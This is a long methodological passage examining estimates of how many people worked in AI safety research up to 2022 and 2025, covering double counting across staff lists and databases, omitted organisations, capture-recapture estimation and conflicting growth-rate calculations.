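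The label "complementary roles" also covers more jobs than the calculation does. Hilton's examples in the profile included journalism and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. AI Watch excludes funders by design, and a ratio based on the staff of AI safety organisations doesn't cover journalists at newspapers or donors who work at banks. The 800 is best read as a very rough estimate of the other staff at organisations in the field.

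## People counted twice, people who had left, and people missed

Most of the larger estimates came from adding up lists of people, which counts anyone on two lists twice. Lists also include people who have left the field and omit people nobody thought to add. The first two errors raise the total and the third lowers it, so the total can be about right even if many entries are wrong.

### How one person enters a total twice

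A DeepMind researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum appears on both a staff list and a list of forum authors. A mentor on the training programme SERI MATS, which had about six mentors in the summer of 2022, could appear on both the programme's website and an employer's. University researchers often have a second affiliation with a nonprofit. Rice's database, AI Watch, lists Scott Emmons under CHAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research, each of which has its own row in McAleese's table.

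For two lists, the correct total is

total = people on list A + people on list B − people on both

If a laboratory has 20 safety researchers, a forum has 50 regular authors, and 12 people belong to both groups, the total is 20 + 50 − 12 = 58, not 70. With three lists, the estimator adds the lists together and subtracts the overlap between each pair. Anyone on all three lists has then been counted three times and subtracted three times, so the estimator has to add them back once.

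Someone who works half time at each of two organisations should be listed twice in an FTE count, adding 0.5 to each organisation's row. The count is too high if the estimator sees the name on both staff pages and adds 1 each time.

The June 2024 copy of AI Watch lists some people under more than one organisation. It has 25 people under the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and 47 under the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge. Eleven people are on both lists, so the 72 entries represent 61 people. Across all 155 organisations there are about 2,060 entries, but 199 people appear under two or more organisations, and nearly 300 of the entries are repeats. Adding up the lists would therefore overstate the number of different names by about 17%.

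Paul Christiano appears under 10 organisations. Many of these repeat listings reflect successive jobs. His include both OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he was working full time by April 2021.

Comparing names doesn't catch every repeat. Chris Olah is listed as "Chris" under Anthropic but "Christopher" under OpenAI and Google Brain, and the list for CHAI includes both Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes. A program that looks for exact matches would count these two people as four.

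The table of people with several affiliations may also have been mistaken for a list of everyone in the database. In November 2022 a forum user, jskatt, asked for the source of somebody's claim that AI Watch had identified "160 notable researchers", but nobody answered. AI Watch introduces the table with "Showing 199 people with positions", which a reader could easily take for the total number of people in the database. If the 160 came from an earlier version of this table, it was the number of people with more than one affiliation.

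### Duplicates in McAleese's count

McAleese at first included a row of 50 people for the Alignment Forum, alongside his rows for organisations. A reader on LessWrong thought that most researchers at several of those organisations also had Alignment Forum accounts, so McAleese had probably counted many of them twice. McAleese replied that only 15% of people who posted about AI safety on LessWrong had Alignment Forum accounts, and that he had subtracted them. This correctly removed the overlap between the two websites, but not the overlap between forum authors and the rows for their employers.

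In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Thomas Kwa checked for this second kind of overlap by listing eight authors of the year's top forum posts. Four of them worked at organisations where McAleese had already counted researchers: Christiano at ARC, Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind, and the pseudonymous author janus at Conjecture. A fifth, Ajeya Cotra, worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was in McAleese's table of non-technical organisations. Kwa concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of the top authors twice.

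If the same proportion held for the whole row, 25 to 31 of the 50 would be duplicates. But people who write the top posts are probably more likely than other authors to work at a well-known organisation. McAleese's later figures imply that only about 30% of recent authors worked at an organisation with its own row, which would make about 15 of the 50 duplicates.

Two days after Kwa's comment, McAleese replaced the row with "Other", a row of 80 people that he had checked by hand. The count rose from 50 to 80 even though he removed duplicates, because he also merged in his separate row for independent researchers and counted academics and trainees who worked at none of the listed organisations. The net change therefore can't show how many duplicates the first version contained.

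His non-technical table had similar problems. Another commenter, Mauricio, found five people on the relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre's website. McAleese had already counted one of them at CSER, and another didn't seem to work on safety. McAleese counted 21 fellows at the centre but noted that many worked at other organisations. He cut his estimate for the centre from 10 to 5 and then to 4. He also found about 45 Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance", but only about eight belonged to researchers outside the organisations he had listed.

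The "Other" row excludes people counted elsewhere, but the named rows can still overlap. McAleese counted 25 of the 40 people on CHAI's website without specifying which 25, so duplicates can't be identified and removed. Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, whose labs have their own rows, are both listed under CHAI in AI Watch and may have been counted twice. Even if ten of CHAI's 25 were also in other rows, McAleese's total would fall only from 277 to 267, or by less than 4%.

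### Inflated lists and former staff

Some totals are too high because the lists behind them include too many people. The clearest example is Leech's headcount, in which tlevin found 40 people at MIRI and 41 at CHAI, far more than either seemed to employ. That headcount was almost certainly the organisation-by-organisation model that accompanied *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*.

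tlevin also questioned Leech's figure of 5.8 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the policy research group in Washington, and asked who there did technical alignment research. Leech replied that there had definitely been some "aligned people" there at the time. This is a reason to think that they cared about the problem, but it doesn't show that they did technical work on it. When asked about people who labelled their Google Scholar profiles "AI safety", he said that he used the site to find leads, not to confirm that someone belonged in the count.

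Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in reply that Leech should have halved his total of 300, which included strategy and policy staff, before comparing it with a figure for technical research. Buck Shlegeris thought the numbers had been far too high even in 2020. Leech was happy to defer to Shlegeris, but wished he had more than "one bit of information" to go on.

Readers questioned five of Leech's rows and offered lower figures for four of them: FHI, CHAI, MIRI and AI Impacts. Using the lowest figure for each of the four cuts the total of 300 by about 85, to 215, and halving that to exclude strategy staff gives about 108 technical researchers. But some of the 85 were probably strategy staff, whom halving would remove a second time, an easy mistake when a total has no names attached. If all 85 were strategy staff, about 150 technical researchers would remain, and if none were, only 65.

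Counts can also include people who have left, because departures are harder to notice than arrivals. A new employee may announce the job or appear on a staff page. When someone leaves, their name usually disappears from the page, and a database contributor has to compare the page with an older copy to notice. In the 2024 copy of AI Watch, 6,172 of 9,061 positions (68%) have no known end date. A missing date may mean that the person still works there or that nobody has checked.

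Each organisation's list mixes present and past positions. Rice lists 185 people under MIRI, including the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, is listed under both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Counting only positions for 2022, as Hilton did for his second estimate, excludes anyone recorded as having left before then, but could still include people whose departure nobody recorded.

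### New organisations and independent researchers

In November 2022 jskatt reported that AI Watch seemed to be missing ARC, Conjecture, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. ARC had been public for about a year and a half by then. AI Watch also lacked five active researchers: Mark Xu, John Wentworth, Rebecca Gorman, Vivek Hebbar and Quintin Pope. jskatt found it strange that such a flawed database had become a source for the best-known introductions to AI safety.

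Rice's contributors later filled some of the gaps. The 2024 copy lists 25 people under ARC, including Xu, 21 under Conjecture, and Hebbar under MIRI. It still omits Wentworth, Gorman, Pope and Apart Research.

New organisations are easy to miss because a compiler has to hear of them before looking for their staff. AI Watch had little money, and in 2024 its funder was paying mostly for updates to organisations it already covered, with some new effective altruist organisations added. In McAleese's figures, nine organisations that started in 2021 or 2022 employed 69 of the 277 technical researchers. A list from the end of 2020, even if otherwise perfect, would therefore have missed a quarter of his total. It might still have included some of these people under former employers, such as the staff who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, in which case the outdated entries and the missing ones would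 cancel out in the total.

McAleese's own table also had gaps. In December 2022 a reader, jskatt, asked about research groups at Charles University in Prague and Carnegie Mellon University, and McAleese added them the following February. They added only five people to the count, but he might not have included them if jskatt hadn't known of both.

Independent researchers are even harder to find, since they have no staff page and may publish only occasionally. AI Watch's separate list of people with no affiliation had 17 names in 2024. McAleese's "Other" row had 80, but it also includes students and trainees. AI Watch can miss even very visible people. It had no entry in 2022 or 2024 for Wentworth, who was by far the most prolific author in McAleese's six months of forum data.

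Six of the eight forum authors Kwa named are in the 2024 copy of AI Watch. The other two, janus and nostalgebraist, write under pseudonyms, so they may be missing or listed under names a reader wouldn't recognise.

### Which way the errors run

These errors affect the main estimates differently:

| Estimate of technical researchers | Makes it too high | Makes it too low | Likely net error |
|---|---|---|---|
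| Leech's headcount, 2020 (about 150, after halving) | Overlong staff lists | Missing organisations | Too high |
| Hogarth and Benaich, 2021 (fewer than 100) | Few known errors of this kind | Everyone outside seven organisations | Too low for the whole field |
| McAleese, 2022 (277) | Overlapping rows; part-time forum authors | Organisations without a row | Unclear |
| Hilton's second AI Watch estimate, 2022 (196) | Unrecorded departures | New organisations; independent researchers | Too low |

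The evidence on Leech's estimate is one-sided because readers checked only entries that looked too large. He thought he had left out a lot, but nobody tried to list the organisations he had missed. Still, readers offered lower figures for four rows that made up about 40% of his 300. By the lowest of those figures, the combined total for the four rows was more than three times too large. His omissions would have to be substantial to offset that.

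The missing entries could explain why Hilton's AI Watch estimate of 196 was lower than the version of McAleese's count that he used, which had 267 technical researchers. By McAleese's figures, ARC, Conjecture and Apart Research had 16 researchers in total. Adding them to Hilton's estimate gives 212, and adding 55 of the 80 people in "Other" would bring it to 267. This assumes that Hilton made no separate allowance for the missing entries and that he would have counted most of "Other" as working full time. He might well have excluded the trainees.

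McAleese's count is harder to judge. He removed the most obvious duplicates, and the remaining overlaps between rows probably inflate the count by about ten people. He also left out Google Brain and Meta for lack of information, and a few safety researchers there could offset the overlaps. The larger uncertainty, which checking for duplicates can't resolve, is how many people in "Other" worked full time.

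The combined figure in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* contains these errors because two of its three inputs do. The third input, the model of academic research, changes the technical average by more than any plausible number of duplicates would.

### Estimating how many people are on neither list

Adding up lists that overlap counts some people twice, but the overlap can also help to estimate how many people both lists missed. Ecologists count fish this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

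For researchers, the two catches are two lists. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of people on each list, m the number on both, and N the unknown size of the field. If being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the share of the first list that also appears on the second should be about the same as the second list's share of the whole field:

m ÷ n₁ ≈ n₂ ÷ N, so N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

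Leech's lists for 2020 included 94 Alignment Forum authors and about 110 researchers from Larks's review of the previous year's work. He called the lists overlapping but didn't publish the size of the overlap. Suppose it was 60. The two lists together would contain 94 + 110 − 60 = 144 people, and the estimate for the field would be (94 × 110) ÷ 60 ≈ 172. About 28 people would then be on neither list. The answer depends heavily on the assumed overlap:

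| People on both lists | Different people on the lists | Estimated field | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 164 | 259 | 95 |
| 60 | 144 | 172 | 28 |
| 80 | 124 | 129 | 5 |

The method fails when the lists share sources. Larks almost certainly read the Alignment Forum to review the year's research, so people who posted there probably had a better than average chance of appearing in his review. Suppose the field had 250 people. Independent lists of these sizes would have about 41 people in common. If Larks's use of the forum raised that to 60, the formula would give 172, which is 78 too few. If one list were copied entirely from part of the other, the formula would give the length of the longer list, as if nobody were missing.

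AI Watch and McAleese's table would make a poor pair for this reason, since both drew on staff pages and LinkedIn. McAleese's "Other" row and his staff lists would be even worse, because he removed everyone who was on both, so m is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

Mismatched names cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If five of the 60 people on both lists used different names on each, an estimator would find only 55 matches and estimate that the field had 188 people instead of 172. Leech knew only 37 of the 94 forum authors to be full time, so the calculation above estimates how many people were publishing on AI safety, including hobbyists, not how many did it as a job. An engineer who never publishes and whose employer doesn't name its staff has almost no chance of being on either list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

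A list of conference attendees would be a more independent comparison for a list of authors, but it would need careful checking. At an effective altruism conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. tlevin looked at the first five alphabetically and found four undergraduates and one PhD student.

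## How fast the field grew before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Put in order of date, the estimates for the years before it look like a record of rapid growth:

| Year | Estimate | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Technical researchers, as Todd estimated in 2022 |
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | Anyone working on how to make AI safe (80,000 Hours) |
| 2020 | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers (Vox) |
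| 2020 | About 150 | The technical half of Leech's headcount, including PhD students |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Long-term alignment researchers at seven organisations (Hogarth and Benaich) |
| 2021 | Fewer than 50 | Full-time safety researchers at the major labs (Hogarth and Benaich) |
| 2022 | About 100 | Ten groups of about ten researchers (Todd's thread) |
| 2022 | 100–200 | Full-time technical researchers (tlevin) |
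| August 2022 | About 200 | The technical two-thirds of Hilton's first estimate |
| September 2022 | 277 | Technical FTE, including trainees and independents (McAleese) |
| December 2022 | About 300 | The technical three-quarters of Hilton's second estimate, with some academics |

Almost no two estimates from different years cover the same people, so the growth rate depends on which ones we compare. Between 2020 and 2022, the field shrank by 18% a year if we compare Leech's 150 with the 100 in Todd's thread. It grew by 15% a year if we compare Leech's 150 with Hilton's 200, and by 135% a year if we compare Vox's 50 with McAleese's 277.

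Comparing two estimates by the same person is safer. Todd's thread gave 30 for 2017 and 100 for 2022, which is growth of 27% a year. But he soon replaced the 100 with 300, which raises the growth rate to 58%. Leech's 150 for 2020 and his guess of 350 FTE for 2022 imply 53% a year. Readers thought his 2020 headcount was far too high, which would make the growth faster, and he warned against relying on the 350. No one in the table, including Todd and Leech, counted the same organisations under the same rules at two dates.

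### From "under 100" to 300 in a year

One published comparison implies that the field at least tripled in twelve months. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), released in October, estimated that 300 safety researchers worked "at large AI labs", compared with under 100 in the previous year's report.

The slide deck, State of AI (2022), has a different version. It gives 300 researchers working full time on AI safety, but doesn't mention large labs or give a figure for 2021. Its source notes cite the 80,000 Hours profile of AI risk, which at the time contained Hilton's first estimate. That estimate covered all types of employer worldwide, and about a third of the 300 people in it worked on strategy, policy or advocacy.

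The launch announcement compared the number of long-term alignment researchers at seven organisations with the number of people worldwide working directly on existential risk from AI. The two counts also used different methods.

Excluding governance lowers the 300 to about 200. Restricting the count to seven organisations lowers it to at most 112, the combined number of researchers at the seven largest named organisations in McAleese's table in September 2022. The 2021 total of "fewer than 100" could mean 95, in which case there was little growth, or 60, in which case there might have been a lot.

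Large labs are also very unlikely to have employed 300 safety researchers at the time. Even the upper bounds in McAleese's table for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (60, 50 and 40) add up to only 150.

The slide has some better evidence that interest was rising. Over 750 people had taken part in an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, donors had created new scholarships, and two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research, had recently started. Most of this concerns people who might join the field later rather than full-time researchers. On their current page about the report, Benaich and Hogarth caption the slide "A small field attracts more people", which the evidence supports much better than a tripling.

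### Two ways to reconstruct the past

McAleese twice estimated past numbers from a recent count. This method uses one list of organisations for every year, so it avoids mixing estimates by different people. But it requires an assumption about how each organisation grew, and he made a different one each time.

In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its current size. If an organisation started in year f and had s researchers in 2022, then in year t it had

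s × (t − f) ÷ (2022 − f)

For example, he gave DeepMind 20 researchers and a founding year of 2012, so the model has 10 researchers there in 2017. He added up the researchers at all the organisations for each year and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rises by about 28% a year from 2000. The number of organisations rose by about 14% a year.

In 2025 he made a new list and assumed that each organisation had been its 2025 size since it was founded. He gave Google DeepMind 30 researchers and a founding year of 2010, so the model includes 30 researchers there every year from 2010. The fitted curves rise by 21% a year for researchers and 24% a year for organisations between 2010 and 2025.

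Applying the two rules to the organisations in his tables gives these totals:

| Year | Straight line, 2022 list | Constant size, 2025 list | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22 | 56 | At most 30, as one participant recalled |
| 2016 | 25 | 108 | |
| 2017 | 39 | 110 | About 30 (Todd); fewer than 100 (80,000 Hours) |
| 2018 | 54 | 134 | 30–76, from the field's spending |
| 2019 | 80 | 134 | |
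| 2020 | 107 | 154 | About 50 (Vox); 65–150 (Leech's headcount, after corrections) |
| 2021 | 137 | 264 | Fewer than 100 at seven organisations |
| 2022 | 237 | 366–396 | 277 (McAleese's own count) |

(The last figure for the 2025 list is a range because McAleese had entered Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40. He agreed to remove one of the rows when a reader noticed.)

The constant-size rule overstates how many people worked in the field in earlier years. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought McAleese's figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and attributed the error to the rule. More than half of his 2015 total comes from counting 30 people at DeepMind, which probably didn't reach that number until years later. He suggested that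 it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew linearly, which is almost exactly the method he had used in 2022.

The straight line fits the early evidence fairly well. It gives 22 researchers for 2015 and 54 for 2018, and the 2018 figure is in the middle of the range that the field's spending could support. The constant-size rule gives 134 for 2018, which would have left less than $70,000 per researcher if Farquhar's total of $9.09 million was roughly complete.

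The straight-line model is less accurate for new organisations. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center all started in 2021, so the model counts no researchers there that year, although Hogarth and Benaich reported that Redwood already had ten people by October. The model counts the six organisations founded in 2022 at full size immediately, because a line that starts and ends in the same year can't rise gradually. It adds 100 researchers between 2021 and 2022, 69 of them from these nine new organisations, but some of that growth happened in 2021.

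An organisation's founding date can also be a poor guide to when its safety research began. McAleese dated all ten researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to 2005, but *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* dates the institute's causal group of about three people to 2021. The same survey dates MIRI's start to about 2005, five years later than McAleese did. The later date hardly changes the totals for 2020, but it matters more for a growth rate measured since 2000, because MIRI is the only organisation on McAleese's list for the first five years.

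### What the forum row and missing organisations do to the curve

McAleese corrected his main count in 2022 but kept older figures for the growth model. The model still includes 50 people for the Alignment Forum, an entry he had replaced elsewhere because of duplicates, and it lists 30 people at CHAI instead of 25. It also leaves out a few groups he added later. Its total for 2022 is therefore 237, compared with his published 277.

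Forum authors account for 25 of the 57 people the model adds between 2019 and 2021. McAleese dated the forum row to 2018, when the forum opened, so the model adds 12 or 13 authors every year from then on. Part of the increase reflects how long the forum had existed, because some authors were doing research before it opened and others were already counted in the rows for their employers.

Both lists are also biased towards organisations that lasted. Every organisation on the 2022 list was still running, and the only closures on the 2025 list happened in 2024. A group that closed in 2020 appears on neither list, so its staff are missing from the past totals. Ought is also missing, although Hogarth and Benaich had named it in 2021 among the smaller organisations focused on alignment. Its absence lowers the totals for earlier years even if it had stopped doing this research by 2022.

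Teams that shrank cause a similar error. McAleese estimated that CHAI had 25 researchers in 2022 but only 10 in 2025, and the constant-size rule applies the figure of 10 to every year back to 2016. Leech thought that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had both declined between 2020 and 2022. Both rules assume that any organisation still open has grown or stayed the same size, so they miss these declines. If many teams shrank, the field was larger in 2019 or 2020 than the straight-line model implies, and it grew more slowly.

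### Why the past keeps getting bigger

One reader of the 2025 update noticed that McAleese now estimated more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, up from fewer than 50 in his earlier model. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If that continued, the reader argued, the true number for 2025 was probably 50 to 100% higher than his count.

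McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and changed the model. Applying the constant-size rule to his old 2022 list gives 110 researchers for 2016, almost the same as the 108 from the new list, so the whole increase for that year came from the rule. The new list does contain some extra organisations from before 2016, but smaller estimates for MIRI and CHAI cancel them out.

The reader's explanation fits 2022 better. About 140 of the people in the new model's estimate for that year belong to groups that had no row of their own in the 2022 count, including 20 at a safety centre at Stanford and 12 in David Bau's interpretability group. Some of them, such as the SERI MATS participants, had been counted under "Other". But McAleese had evidently missed several university groups, and he or somebody else will probably find more.

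The new model also counts later hires as if they were already working in 2022 and earlier. McAleese counted 15 researchers at Anthropic in 2022 and 40 in 2025, so the constant-size rule gives the company 40 in 2021, its first year. A total of 366 to 396 for 2022 therefore combines a better list of organisations with staff numbers from 2025, and is not a correction of the 277.

### Growth between 2019 and 2022

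The long-run average growth rates of 28% and 21% don't describe the last few years before ChatGPT very well. McAleese noted that his 2025 graph rises slowly until about 2020 and then much faster. By the constant-size rule, the number of researchers on his list grew from 50 in 2010 to 154 in 2020, or 12% a year, and then by about 30% a year to 2025.

The two models give similar growth rates for 2019 to 2022, despite their opposite assumptions. The straight-line model rises from 80 researchers to 237, or 44% a year. The constant-size model rises from 134 to between 366 and 396, or 40 to 44% a year.

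This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models get most of their growth from the same founding dates. With the duplicate removed, the 2025 list has 13 groups founded before 2020 and 26 founded from 2020 to 2022. Under the constant-size rule, the total rises only when someone starts an organisation, so a burst of new organisations automatically produces a burst of growth. The list may also miss older groups, since a small group that started in 2012 and closed quietly is harder to find than one that started two years ago. Still, many older groups would have to be missing for the increase to disappear.

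McAleese's 28% is useful as a test of the early guesses. If the field had 277 researchers in 2022 and had been growing at 28% a year, the earlier totals would be

2020: 277 ÷ 1.28² ≈ 169

2019: 277 ÷ 1.28³ ≈ 132

Using the faster rate of 44% gives about 135 for 2020 and 94 for 2019. Both results for 2020 are far above Vox's 50. To get from 50 to 277 in two years, the field would have had to grow by

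√(277 ÷ 50) − 1 ≈ 135% a year

or more than double every year. The 2022 table makes this hard to believe. Leaving out the "Other" row and the organisations that McAleese dated to 2021 or 2022, the remaining groups had 128 researchers. If the whole field had only 50 in 2020, these mostly older groups would have had to grow at least two and a half times over in two years. Some were probably shrinking, and OpenAI lost a large group of staff to Anthropic.

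A difference in scope more likely explains most of the gap. McAleese's total is about 5.5 times Vox's. Two years of growth at 28% a year would multiply the field by 1.6, leaving a factor of 3.4 to be explained by differences in who was included and by error. With growth of 44% a year, the remaining factor is 2.7.

A strict but not extreme definition accounts for a good part of this. Vox's figure was for people working full time on technical AI safety, which, read strictly, might exclude students and hobbyists. Dropping the "Other" row reduces McAleese's total to 197 and the required growth rate to 98% a year. Also dropping CHAI and the labs of Bowman, Steinhardt and Krueger, where graduate students made up much of the staff, reduces them to 149 and 73%. That is still very fast, so Vox's figure of 50 was probably too low even for a strict definition.

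### New organisations and people who moved

Not all of the 69 researchers at the organisations founded in 2021 and 2022 were new to the field. Hogarth and Benaich write that many of OpenAI's leading researchers left to start Anthropic, and they name eight who did. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before he started the Alignment Research Center, and Shlegeris had worked at MIRI before Redwood. Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, had co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that began on a chat server in 2020.

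A move between employers adds one person to the field only if the old employer hires a replacement. If all of McAleese's other rows had stayed the same size since 2020 and everyone at the new organisations was new to the field, the total would have grown from 208 to 277, or 15% a year. If instead a third of the people at the new organisations had left safety jobs at the older ones, and nobody had replaced them, the total would have started at 231 and grown 9 or 10% a year. Both rates exclude any growth in the older organisations, which would raise them.

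Both back-projections can miscount researchers who changed organizations. Chris Olah, for example, did interpretability research at OpenAI before he left for Anthropic. The straight-line model calculates OpenAI's size in 2020 from its 2022 staff, after he and his colleagues had left, and counts nobody at Anthropic before 2022. Unless OpenAI replaced them, the model omits these researchers from the 2020 total and counts them as new in 2022.

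Some of the people who moved may have added to the count without necessarily adding to the amount of safety research. Tom Brown had built the infrastructure for training OpenAI's largest language models, which most estimators would have called capabilities work. If he did the same job at a company that described itself as an "AI safety and research company", an estimator might start to count him. Jack Clark had been OpenAI's policy director, so a careful count of technical researchers should have left him out at both companies.

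Rice's database gives an idea of how common such moves were. It lists nine people under both OpenAI and Anthropic, or ten counting Olah, who appears under two versions of his name. The list dates from 2024 and covers all kinds of jobs, but if most of the ten did technical safety work, they could make up a large part of the 15 researchers McAleese counted at Anthropic.

An EleutherAI volunteer who had been doing alignment research in the evenings and then took a job at Conjecture was already in the field, but the move could easily turn 0.2 FTE into 1. This is real growth in full-time work, but a headcount would miss it.

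### Start dates and publications

Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's list of safety organisations would help to check these rates. The dates in Rice's AI Watch come closest to a record of hiring:

| Year | Positions with a start date in that year |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 841 |
| 2019 | 872 |
| 2020 | 876 |
| 2021 | 931 |
| 2022 | 717 |

If the field had been growing by 28% a year with steady turnover, the number of new positions should have grown at about the same rate, from 872 in 2019 to more than 1,400 in 2021. Instead, the number rose by only 7% over those two years. The fall in 2022 would be even harder to reconcile with rapid growth.

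But the start dates are a poor measure of growth in technical researchers, because the database covers every kind of job. About one position in eight has no start date. The fall in 2022 may also reflect late data entry, since contributors were slow to add several new organisations. Because of these gaps, a flat trend in the database is weak evidence that hiring was flat.

Publications grew much faster. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, with output rising 315% over the period. If that means the 2022 total was 4.15 times the 2017 total, output grew about 33% a year.

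Most of these articles have little to do with the researchers in McAleese's table. ETO defines AI safety broadly, and its largest themes include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from). It counts an average of 5,000 articles a year. In the review that Leech used, Larks found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work for 2019, a hundredth as many. The number of people trying to prevent a catastrophe could therefore have doubled or halved without visibly changing ETO's series.

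ETO measured something closer to the adjacent academic work in Leech's model, and its data suggest that this work was also growing quickly, though it made up only about 2% of all AI research. One reader of McAleese's 2025 update pointed out that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years, which is 41% a year. If so, safety research would be shrinking as a share of the whole field if it grew 21 or 28% a year, and roughly holding its share if it grew 40 to 44%.

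A narrower collection of publications would be more useful. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered alignment writing from several media. Their summary of the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, reports that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. They also trained a classifier on the collection, and it found relevant articles they had left out. A similar classifier could help find people missing from hand-made lists, such as academics with no link to a safety organisation.

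Estimating the number of researchers from the number of articles requires another assumption. McAleese showed that doubling the number of authors doubles the number of articles if authors follow Lotka's law and its exponent stays the same. But the exponent may well have changed as the field gained places to publish short pieces. A researcher who wrote one long paper in 2017 might have written one long paper and six forum posts in 2021, which would increase that researcher's article count sevenfold without adding an author. Even a correct count of authors would include hobbyists and people with other jobs.

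McAleese counted about 600 FTE in technical AI safety in September 2025, the latest count available, up from 277 in September 2022. That is growth of about 29% a year, but part of the increase comes from groups that already existed in 2022 but were missing from his earlier list.
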